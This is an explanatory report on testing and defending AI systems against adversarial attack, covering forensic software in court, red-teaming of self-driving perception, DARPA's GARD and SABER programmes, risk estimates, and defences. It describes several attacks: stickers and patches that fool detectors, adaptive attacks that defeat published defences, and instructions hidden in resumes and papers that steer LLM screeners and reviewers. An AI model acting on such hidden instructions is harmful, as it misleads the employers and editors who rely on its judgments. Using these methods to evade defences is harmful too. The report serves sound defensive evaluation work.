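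Even an independent study with excellent results may be weak evidence that a tool is right in a particular case. A tool that is right about 99% of samples could still be wrong about every sample of one rare type, which may include the defendant's.

Abebe and colleagues state their test as follows:

**tool A passes if check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F**

Each Q is a set of test cases (formally, a probability distribution over them), and F is the collection of sets that the defence has chosen. The check compares the tool's errors on each set with a limit. The tool must pass on every set, so good results on easy samples cannot make up for bad results on relevant ones. The separate recall figures for emails and reports in document review guard against the same kind of misleading average.

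### The DNA example

Their running example is probabilistic genotyping software, which helps analysts interpret DNA from several people mixed together, as on a door handle. The program takes the mixture from the crime scene and the defendant's DNA profile and estimates a likelihood ratio:

**probability of this mixture if the defendant contributed ÷ probability if an unrelated person did instead**

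A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA mixture is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed to it than if they did not. It does not mean that the defendant is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent, because the odds of guilt also depend on the other evidence, and a person can leave DNA on an object without committing the crime.

More than 20 factors affect DNA analysis programs, including the number of contributors and the quantity and quality of the DNA. In a prominent case in 2016, two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same sample. The maker of one popular program, STRmix, says that laboratories have used it in more than 220,000 cases worldwide.

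Suppose the defendant's sample contains DNA from two people, with between 100 and 200 picograms in total (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). One person contributed two to four times as much as the other. Abebe and colleagues suggest three test sets for such a case, each made up of two-person mixtures:

| Set | What else its mixtures share with the defendant's sample | What a failure might mean |
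|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | 100–200 picograms of DNA | The program struggles with this quantity |
| Q₂ | Equipment from the same manufacturer | The program's settings do not suit the equipment |
| Q₃ | A ratio between 2:1 and 4:1 | The program struggles to separate unequal shares |

The defence takes matching samples from existing studies whose contributors are known. It then chooses a measure, such as how often the program wrongly includes a non-contributor, and sets a limit. For example, a program might make 10 errors on 1,000 known mixtures, an overall rate of 1%. If all 10 are among the 50 mixtures in Q₁, the error rate there is 20%, and the program fails.

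Abebe and colleagues did not run any DNA program, so their example explains the method without showing that a particular product is unreliable. The method also requires many test samples that match the defendant's. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, a program must analyse 59 such samples without error. With 10 samples and no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. One public database that Abebe and colleagues mention has several hundred mixtures, but few of those may match the defendant's sample on two or three features at once.

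Under this proposal, a program fails the check if there are too few samples to measure its performance with confidence. This is reasonable in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case, but the jury should be told whether the program failed because it made errors or because nobody had tested it enough.

Testing many sets creates the opposite problem, because a sound program can fail some tests by chance. Twenty features can form 190 pairs. If the program had a 5% chance of failing each test, and the tests were independent, it would almost certainly fail at least one of the 190. The defence therefore needs to explain its choice of features before it sees the results, or correct for the number of tests. Abebe and colleagues recognise that too many narrow sets would rule out all statistical software. They also accept that a defence could pick only known failures, which the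 prosecution could challenge as irrelevant, and that their method does not settle such disputes.

Getting access to the software is often harder for the defence than working out how to test it. Some vendors claim that their software is a trade secret, and others refuse research licences to independent scientists. In one TrueAllele case, the company at first offered the defence team only a read-only iPad to view the code, with pen and paper for notes. Most defence offices also lack technical staff. Abebe and colleagues suggest ready-made testing tools, statements by scientists that lawyers can reuse across cases, and public money for specialists within defence offices. Judges could protect a company's secrets by restricting who may see the software, while still letting the defence run it.

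### What US courts ask about these tools

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The expert must have enough facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Judges also use the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, including whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, peer review, standards for its use, and acceptance by scientists. Some states instead use the older *Frye* test, which asks whether the method is generally accepted in its field.

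A party may offer a program's output without calling an expert to defend it. Proposed Rule 707 would require such output to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, with comments due by 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force as of October 2026 and, on the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court must approve a new rule and Congress must then have time to object.

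Rule 702, the *Daubert* factors and the proposed rule do not specifically mention deliberate attacks on the tool. The error-rate factor comes closest, but a rate measured on ordinary samples does not show how often the tool fails under attack, as the example of the disputed recordings shows. A lawyer can still raise the issue under the requirement that the expert applied the method reliably to the case. For example, if one party supplied the only copy of a recording, a judge could ask whether the expert's detector has been tested against deliberately altered files.

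These rules also cover only what a party offers as evidence. If a licence-plate alert leads police to stop a car and they find a stolen gun, the prosecutor will offer the gun, and the reliability of the alert may never come up. The defence can challenge the stop only if it knows what prompted the stop. Sims describes a policy in Wapello County, Iowa, under which officers were never to mention licence-plate readers during traffic stops or in reports, and were to admit using them only when a lawyer asked directly. If a report had to refer to the technology, officers were to call it "county resources", which gives a defence lawyer no obvious reason to ask for the camera's error rate.

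## Testing whether a system withstands an attacker who adapts

Testers can learn little from ordinary error rates about how a system copes with deliberate attacks, so they have to attack it themselves. They first decide what they are testing for, then attack the model on a computer, the whole system in simulation and the real machine on a closed site. Finally, they study the defence and design new attacks to get around it, usually back on the computer. Each step has a common mistake that can make the result misleading.

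### Before the first attack

Testers begin by fixing the threat model in writing. For a car that reads stop signs, it might allow an attacker who owns the same model of car, but has no access to its software, to cover up to a quarter of a sign with stickers. The developer's usual mistake is to decide that an attack was unrealistic after it succeeds and narrow the threat model to exclude it, which fits the claim to the results.

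The testers then choose which failure counts as a successful attack, such as the car running a stop sign. The usual mistake is to report the share of frames in which the attack fools the detector as if it were the share of journeys in which the car fails. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the car never ran a stop sign, even the one its detector missed in most frames.

Defences against patches that hide people from detectors should be judged by whether the detector still finds those people. Some studies have instead scored them by how accurately they locate the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet protected the detector best.

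An automated attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is by searching for the wrong kind of error. Some defences add spare labels to a classifier to catch altered pictures. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that standard attack programs accept any label except the correct one, so they push the picture towards a spare label, which is the easiest to reach and harmless to the defender. The test therefore does not show whether a better-aimed search could reach a harmful label.

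Next, the testers measure how the system performs without an attack, at the same distances and in the same light, so that they do not blame the attack for failures that would have happened anyway. They should also try a harmless sticker of the same size, and run the defence on unaltered scenes. PAD, one of the defences that Zheng and colleagues tested, sometimes misidentified people as patches, causing the detector to make errors. It also took about 30 seconds to process each image, and a car at 30 mph travels about 400 metres in that time.

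### Attacking the model alone

Testers who attack the model on a computer can easily try thousands of altered files and give themselves full knowledge of the weights. But many testers try only the attacks that the defence was built to stop. Zheng and colleagues retrained one defence, Adyolo, on a large collection of patches. The protected detector then had an average precision of 71% to 79% against five kinds of patch in the collection, but only 22% and 38% against two kinds left out of the training.

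Averages can also hide a weakness. The three best defences in the comparison raised average precision from 31% with no defence to about 76%. Against the worst combination of patch and detector, they scored 56%, 47% and 41%. The worst figure matters more than the average because an attacker who can choose the patch will choose one that works.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running many attacks and counting the classifier as fooled on a picture if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures and a second fools it on a different 40. Each attack alone leaves the classifier 60% accurate, but an attacker using both reduces its accuracy to 20%.

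### The whole system in simulation

The testers then put the model into a simulated vehicle that includes tracking, planning and brakes. The simulation should be closed-loop, meaning that each action changes what the sensors receive next. Recorded video is not closed-loop, because the car's course in it is fixed whatever the software decides.

The most common mistake is to skip testing the whole system. The 2022 survey *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* found that 74.6% of the studies it covered tested only a component. It also cites evidence that an attack on a camera's object detector can succeed up to 98% of the time without affecting tracking.

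Some attacks still look dangerous when the whole system is tested. Wang and colleagues also simulated an attack in which a pedestrian wears a T-shirt with a printed pattern. Collisions occurred in 47% of runs on average with the original attack, and redesigning it for the whole system raised the rate to 82%. The comparison lists no runs with an ordinary T-shirt, so it does not show how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

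Newer driving models have also failed closed-loop tests. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons in text before it acts. Attacks on the vehicle's planned path succeeded 72% of the time against the earlier version and 48% against the later one, and successful attacks typically led to new safety violations.

### Real hardware and enough trials

A simulation includes only the effects that its designers thought of, so testers also need a real machine on a closed site. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on hardware because an attack's success against one component predicts little about its effect on the whole car. Defences also need physical tests. PAD was among the best defences against patches in digital images, but many others beat it when Zheng and colleagues photographed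 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels.

Physical trials are slow, so testers often run too few of them and treat a clean result as proof. Suppose a car stops correctly in all of 60 independent trials of one attack. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the testers can calculate how high it could plausibly be. If the car fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of 60 clean trials is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

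**1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or about 5%**

The test has therefore ruled out failure rates well above one in 20, but a car that failed on one approach in 50 would still have a 30% chance of passing it. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates the highest failure rate compatible with the results. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials. Ten clean runs, as in each of the stop-sign simulations, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

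The trials must also be independent. Sixty passes in one afternoon share the same sunlight, car and sticker. If the testers instead made ten passes on each of six days, and all the passes on a given day always turned out the same way, they would effectively have six trials, and the upper bound would be 39%. Video frames from a single approach are even less independent than separate passes.

### Letting the testers adapt

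A system that withstands an attack in each of 299 trials may still fail against a different attack. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. Testers who only replay published attacks measure resistance to attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

A small test can easily miss a weakness that a patient attacker would find. If each candidate sticker has an independent 2% chance of defeating the system, an attacker who tries 100 on a copy of it has an 87% chance of success, as worked out earlier. A tester who tries only ten has an 18% chance of finding one that works, and would need to try 149 for a 95% chance. These figures are only a rough guide. Candidates from the same program often fail for the same reason, so 100 of them may amount to far fewer independent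 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do better than 2% on the next attempt.

The same arithmetic can also lead testers to overestimate an attack. If a useless sticker has a 2% chance of appearing to work because of a passing cloud or a late braking command, 100 useless stickers will probably produce at least one apparent success. Testers should repeat the winning attack in fresh trials before reporting its success rate.

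When a developer fixes a weakness, the testers have to attack the system again, using knowledge of the fixed version. Otherwise, they show only that the old attack no longer works. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers hold back when training a model. Either one loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the system afterwards and still reports the old score.

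### Defences that failed adaptive tests

Many published defences have failed such tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then studied nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, and they got past all seven, at least in part.

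An obfuscated gradient disrupts the attacker's search without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the model receives it. Rounding removes most tiny changes, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the search. A harmful change may still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for it in another way.

Testers can check whether an attack is too weak to test a defence by removing the limit on how much it can change the image. With no limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign, so an attack that still fails must have a faulty search. Results also need caution when the search is difficult. Zheng and colleagues found the defences PAD and DIFFender relatively resistant to adaptive attacks. They attribute this to PAD's complex model, which makes gradients hard to use,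 and to the randomness in DIFFender. Either could make one search fail, but a better search might still succeed.

Developers' adaptive tests have often been too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated 13 defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. Developers who hope their defence works have little reason to keep looking for attacks after the first few fail, so assessors should give more weight to tests by people who would gain from breaking it.

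Much the same problem persisted in 2025 and 2026. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the reported attack success rates for most had originally been near zero. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) reported that researchers had kept using fixed attacks to test new defences against the reconstruction of a model's training data, and that simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more of the data. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that evaluation has become harder with language models, partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure.

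These tests can fairly be criticised for assuming an unusually capable attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. A vandal may never mount an attack that needs so much computing. The solution is to report results separately for each level of attacker knowledge and effort, so that a defence that stops only casual attackers gets credit only for stopping them.

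Automation could reduce the effort of adaptive attacks, though Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that such attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but 13% of those from real research, and a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. These scores date from March 2025. AI models have since become much better at programming, so the scores probably understate what an attacker could automate now.

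### GARD: shared tools for testing defences

The US defence research agency DARPA invited proposals for its GARD programme in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often tested them with simple measures that might have little to do with security. The programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, identify what makes them more robust, and produce defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA planned to test those defences in realistic scenarios.

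In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that four resources were freely available:

- Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a code library that began outside GARD and supplies many of Armory's attacks.
- APRICOT, a set of images for testing defences against printed patches.
- A self-study collection from Google Research, made up of defences already known to be broken, on which testers can practise finding the faults.

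Armory and ART make it easier to repeat a test and compare defences. But a developer who runs only the tools' stock attacks has not tested whether a defence withstands an attacker who adapts to it. The self-study collection addresses this problem more directly by training people to look for the weakness in a particular defence.

In March 2024, Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department and could adapt them to military needs. Turek described GARD's defences as state of the art, but DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) gives no test results to support this and names no weapon or vehicle that uses them. The Pentagon requested $10 million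 for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

### SABER: attacking military systems in the field

GARD's successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), shifts the focus from defences to attackers. It aims to build a model red team, a group that imitates an enemy to find weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* page states that researchers have usually tested attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that the operational risks to military AI "remain largely unknown". The red team will attack ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

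*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for potential contractors by the programme's manager, may overstate the gap in claiming that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. In late 2023, Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles at a training area in South Australia. A US defence official called the work "rigorous red teaming", although *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) reports no results.

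SABER's plan follows much of the procedure above. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian thinks earlier work focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The red team may therefore combine physical objects, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, as long as they affect the AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will receive different amounts of information about the target, to show how much an attacker's access matters.

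The plan calls for four months of preparation, followed by a nine-month exercise with a ground vehicle and another with a drone. Each exercise includes four experiments, so the red team can learn from one and adapt for the next. The main measures are the ground vehicle's average speed and the drone's mission success, which both reflect how the whole system performs.

Bastian's slides combine the results into a single score for the red team:

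**R = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)**

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, adjusted to a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. The goal is to raise R by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

The score could rise even if the attack did no more damage. Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, and T and C are also 0.5. With equal weights, R is 2. If the team then halves the time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, R rises to 3, a 50% improvement that exceeds the goal. Reducing time and cost matters, but a commander would need P, T and C separately to know whether the vehicle can still do its job.

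As of early October 2026, no SABER results appear to be public, and the latest news concerns contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) that BAE Systems received $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the planned schedule started when Kitware announced its contract, the first exercise would last until about June 2027. The plan separates classified work from the rest, so DARPA may never publish details of any serious weakness.

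## Estimating how likely an attack is and what it would cost

A test might show that a sticker makes a car run a stop sign on 5% of approaches. The danger to the public also depends on how many people try it and how often a missed stop injures someone. An assessor can combine these figures into an expected harm:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt causes a system-level effect × chance that the effect causes harm × average size of the harm**

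### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose people tamper with 20 stop signs a year in a city, 5% of attempts make a driverless car run the sign, and 2% of those violations injure one person:

**20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 injuries a year**

That is one violation a year and, on average, one injury every 50 years. If an injury costs $500,000, the expected cost is $10,000 a year. If someone then publishes a pattern that anybody can print, and attempts rise a hundredfold to 2,000 a year while nothing else changes, the expected toll rises to 2 injuries and $1 million a year, even though the attack works no better than before.

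Other factors often change, however. Publication also alerts the manufacturer, and an update that cut the success rate to 0.5% would reduce the figure to 0.2 injuries. Some attacks also get weaker as they spread. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* that self-promotional text raised an applicant's ranking when few applicants used it, but the advantage faded as more did.

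The assessor must also define an attempt consistently, because an altered sign may stay up for weeks and be passed by many cars. If the 5% is the chance of a violation each time a car approaches a sign, and 50 driverless cars pass each of 20 signs, the result is 1,000 approaches, 50 violations and one injury a year.

Tests can measure the success rate, and ordinary crash records give some idea of how often a missed stop injures someone. The number of attempts is harder to estimate because it depends on what strangers decide to do. If the plausible ranges are 2 to 200 attempts a year, a 1% to 20% chance that an attempt causes a missed stop, and a 0.5% to 5% chance that a missed stop causes an injury, the estimate ranges from 0.0001 to 2 injuries a year. Attempts account for a factor of 100 in that range, more than either of the other inputs, so better information about attackers would narrow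 it most.

### Why a fleet can fail all at once

If 2,000 attempts succeed or fail independently, a typical year brings about 100 violations and two injuries. But cars with identical software tend to share the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, the pattern has a 5% chance of working on every car and a 95% chance of working on none. The expected number of injuries is still two a year, but the most likely number is zero, and if the pattern works it is about 40. An insurer that had set aside only enough money for two injuries would then fall far short.

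The sign tests on four production cars, which UC Irvine (2025) publicised, fit this second picture better, because each attack either always worked on a given car function or always failed.

Driverless taxis have also failed together without an attacker. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stuck in the streets. Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that people had to move more than 60 of them, and that some had blocked emergency crews. TNW (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars. In Atlanta in May 2026, residents tried to keep empty Waymos out of a dead-end street by placing a child's plastic traffic sign at the entrance. Eight cars got stuck trying to turn round, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents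 Fought Back* (2026). The article is weak evidence and offers no technical explanation, but if it is right, a single toy made eight cars fail in the same way.

A shared weakness does less damage if the operator notices it quickly. If a pattern always worked and was tried 2,000 times a year, suspending the service after two days would limit it to about 11 violations. Suspension has its own drawbacks, which Waymo accepted when it paused its service during the power cut, as Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026) reports.

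### What people do to robotaxis

A short search of incident databases and the press found research and stunts, but no case in which someone maliciously altered a sign or deceived a car's sensors and caused confirmed harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 159* covers Tencent's lane tests on a Tesla, and the database also holds a report of McAfee's speed-limit test. In 2024, an Arizona content creator got Waymos to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, notes no actual harm.

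Ordinary interference is much more common. In San Francisco, activists disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, a tactic called "coning". Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared* links the tactic to the group Safe Street Rebel and says that Waymo called it vandalism. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* explains that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car can't pass. The activists exploit this cautious rule and don't need to fool the perception model, which correctly detects the cone.

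Cuthbertson describes a man in Denver who allegedly blocked Waymos with his own car and traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Waymo attributes at least 30 attacks to him since its service there began in September 2026. One man may therefore have made more attempts in a few months than the worked example assumes for a whole city in a year.

Even the cost of these attacks is uncertain. Cuthbertson puts Waymo's cleaning costs at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would come to $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 attacks. But Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* gives a total so far of about $2,000.

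Other incidents were more serious. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes three passengers trapped for six minutes while a man punched the windows. The car would not move with a person so close, and Waymo's support staff did not take control of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) alleges that a man put a cone on one car's sensors and, weeks later, stamped in the windscreen of another with a passenger inside. Heise's *Vandalism* reports that at least five Waymos burned during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, and that the company told reporters it thought they had merely been in the wrong place.

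People can also disrupt a driverless taxi service without touching a car. In a stunt described in The Independent's *Prankster sends 50 Waymo driverless taxis to dead-end street in San Francisco*, 50 people ordered Waymos to the same street at once. Waymo disabled rides within two blocks until morning.

This record suggests that people are likely to try to obstruct or damage robotaxis, and it fits the argument that attackers choose easy methods. It tells us much less about how likely someone is to try to make a car hit a person, because cones, crowds and blockades make a car stop, whereas the most dangerous sign attacks keep it moving.

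The absence of known injuries from sign attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add 4 million a week. If no attacker has caused an injury in that distance, the rule used earlier for clean trials gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 270 million, or one injury per 90 million miles. At the current mileage, there could still be up to about two injuries a year, as many as in the example with the published pattern.

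### Hidden text in 196,682 resumes

Attempts to mislead language models are easier to count because the document containing the attempt survives. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 resumes in two collections from hireEZ, a recruitment company. A program looked for text that a computer could extract but a person could hardly see, and a language model then judged whether somebody had hidden it to manipulate the screening. This method flagged 2,030 resumes, or 1.19% of one collection and 0.91% of the other.

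Hand checks suggested that 86.1% of the flags were correct, which would leave about 1,750 resumes with hidden text, or 0.9%. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because the program could have missed some. They read 100 resumes that two different detectors had passed and found no hidden text. But that result is compatible with hidden text in up to 3% of the roughly 61,000 resumes that both detectors passed, or about 1,800 missed cases, compared with about 720 found. The true share could therefore be as high as 4%.

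The hidden text consisted of keywords, such as lists of skills, rather than instructions in 90.5% of the flagged resumes in one collection and 95.7% in the other. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening by language model was common, probably to fool ordinary keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues count both keywords and instructions as prompt injection, but only about 140 resumes, or one in 1,400, contain text meant to work as an instruction. Duke University's account of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), wrongly describes the whole 1% as containing hidden instructions.

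The trend is also easy to misread. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of resumes with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Kingery reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, but this can only refer to the number of such resumes, because their share in the newer collection fell from about 1.5% to 1.0% over that period. Most of the increase therefore came from a growing number of applications.

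Kingery also quotes one of the researchers, Tianlong Chen, on the videos and free templates that teach the technique. These can spread an attack to people with no technical skill, although the rate did not triple in any period measured. Chen adds that some applicants may not have known their template contained hidden text, so some cases may not have been deliberate.

The study gives an attempt rate for the risk formula but no success rate, because the researchers had no hiring decisions to compare and chose not to test live systems. Success rates in the laboratory can be high. Search Engine Journal describes an experiment in which Federico Torrielli and colleagues hid instructions in 100 research papers and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. Instructions to steer the review in the author's favour worked more than 98% of the time. However, an editor or employer may not act on a model's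 biased review.

An assessor also cannot apply the 1% to court filings, because a job applicant risks little beyond one rejection and a litigant risks much more. But the risk to professional reputation does not always deter people. Search Engine Journal also reports that an analysis by Zhicheng Lin identified 18 academic manuscripts with hidden prompts for AI reviewers, all of which carried their authors' names.

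### The three settings compared

Some real attempts fit neither "failed" nor "caused harm", because nobody has published a measurement of what they did.

| | Self-driving cars | Military systems | Evidence and legal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research demonstrations | Altered signs, lane stickers, mirrors | Patches on vehicles and in aerial images | The false login page in a legal assistant |
| Public stunts | The stop-sign T-shirt; 50 taxis sent to one street | None found | The patterned car at Def Con |
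| Failed attempts | The toy sign in Atlanta, which stopped cars but did not keep them away | None confirmed by a published test | The Connecticut and Brazilian filings |
| Real attempts, effect unknown | None found | Striped trucks; tyres on aircraft | Hidden text in resumes, as the nearest comparison |
| Confirmed harm | None found from altered signs or deceived sensors; damage and trapped passengers from ordinary interference | None publicly confirmed | No legal decision known to have changed |

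The visible striped trucks support the claim that armies try to mislead recognition software, but the military record does not show how often the attempts succeed. A yearly average of past attempts would also be a poor forecast, because an army that finds an effective pattern will paint it on as many vehicles as it can. A higher success rate therefore leads to more attempts, and an assessor who changes only one of the two estimates will underestimate the risk.

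Courts have caught some litigants hiding instructions in filings, but the legal record can't show how many others have succeeded. Similarly, someone spent a year on an attack on surveillance cameras and tested it in a single public drive past a Flock camera, but this doesn't show how many drivers would use it.

### Why the record misses attacks

Secrecy hides most of the military evidence, since neither the deceived army nor the one that deceived it gains from publishing it.

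An attack on a self-driving car can go on record as an accident. If the car runs a stop sign with a graffiti-like sticker on it, the police may report only that the car failed to stop. Someone would have to examine the sign and compare it with the car's camera footage to recognise an attack.

Successful evasions may leave no record, whether a licence-plate reader misses a car or a judge relies on a slanted summary. The known court filings with hidden text are therefore mostly the ones that failed. Nobody has measured what share of attempts courts notice. If they notice one in ten, the two known cases imply about 20 attempts, and if they notice one in 100, about 200.

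Victims also choose what to report. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Waymo documented 30 egg attacks in Denver but authorised its investigators to take only seven to the police. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* describes Arizona police reports in which Waymo's drivers asked not to pursue a prosecution or the company refused to hand over footage. Waymo denied trying to avoid bad publicity and said it reported incidents it considered dangerous.

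Databases can also overcount attacks by including events in which nobody attacked a model. The OECD's monitor lists *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024), a case about slashed tyres, and *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), in which the car's caution left passengers trapped while people attacked the vehicle. Both belong in a study of robotaxi safety, but counting them as adversarial attacks would inflate the number of attempts in the formula.

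## Choosing defences and knowing their limits

Once an assessor has estimated the risk of an attack, the next step is to compare defences. Each one has drawbacks, such as expense, delay or new mistakes on ordinary inputs. Where attacks are rare, the new mistakes can do more harm than the attacks would have done.

### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each batch of pictures, a program searches for the changes within a fixed limit that most increase the loss. It then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered pictures correctly. Training takes much longer because each search requires several extra runs of the model. The model is also usually less accurate on unaltered pictures.

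*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in 10 categories, the most resistant model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% when a standard set of attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the most resistant model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on them.

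On ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the 30 resistant models average 73.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under attack. On unaltered pictures, they are about 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or similar design, and about 18 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. The smaller gap is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to add adversarial training to an existing design, and the larger one to a buyer choosing between products. The smaller gap may be an underestimate, because Bunzel used scores from ordinary models trained with an older recipe.

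The CIFAR-10 figures give a rough idea of when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, and let a be the share of pictures that attackers alter. The resistant model's extra mistakes on ordinary pictures equal the mistakes it prevents when:

**0.059 × (1 − a) = 0.753 × a, so a ≈ 0.07**

The resistant model therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures. Attackers alter far fewer than 7% of road signs to fool cars, but an army might disguise more than 7% of its trucks. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, though a mistake an attacker chooses may do more damage than a random one.

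Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. Bunzel's figures are for faint changes spread over a whole picture, so we can infer little from them about stickers. Gilmer and colleagues defeated a digit classifier that had been adversarially trained, and the defence Adyolo did badly against patches left out of its training.

### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) provides this guarantee by covering parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks, and checking whether the answer changes.

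*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this masking defence to pictures of German road signs. The paper assumes that the attacker adds one square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. The defence uses 36 overlapping masks, placed so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is. The software runs the classifier with each mask in turn and, if the answers disagree, with pairs of masks.

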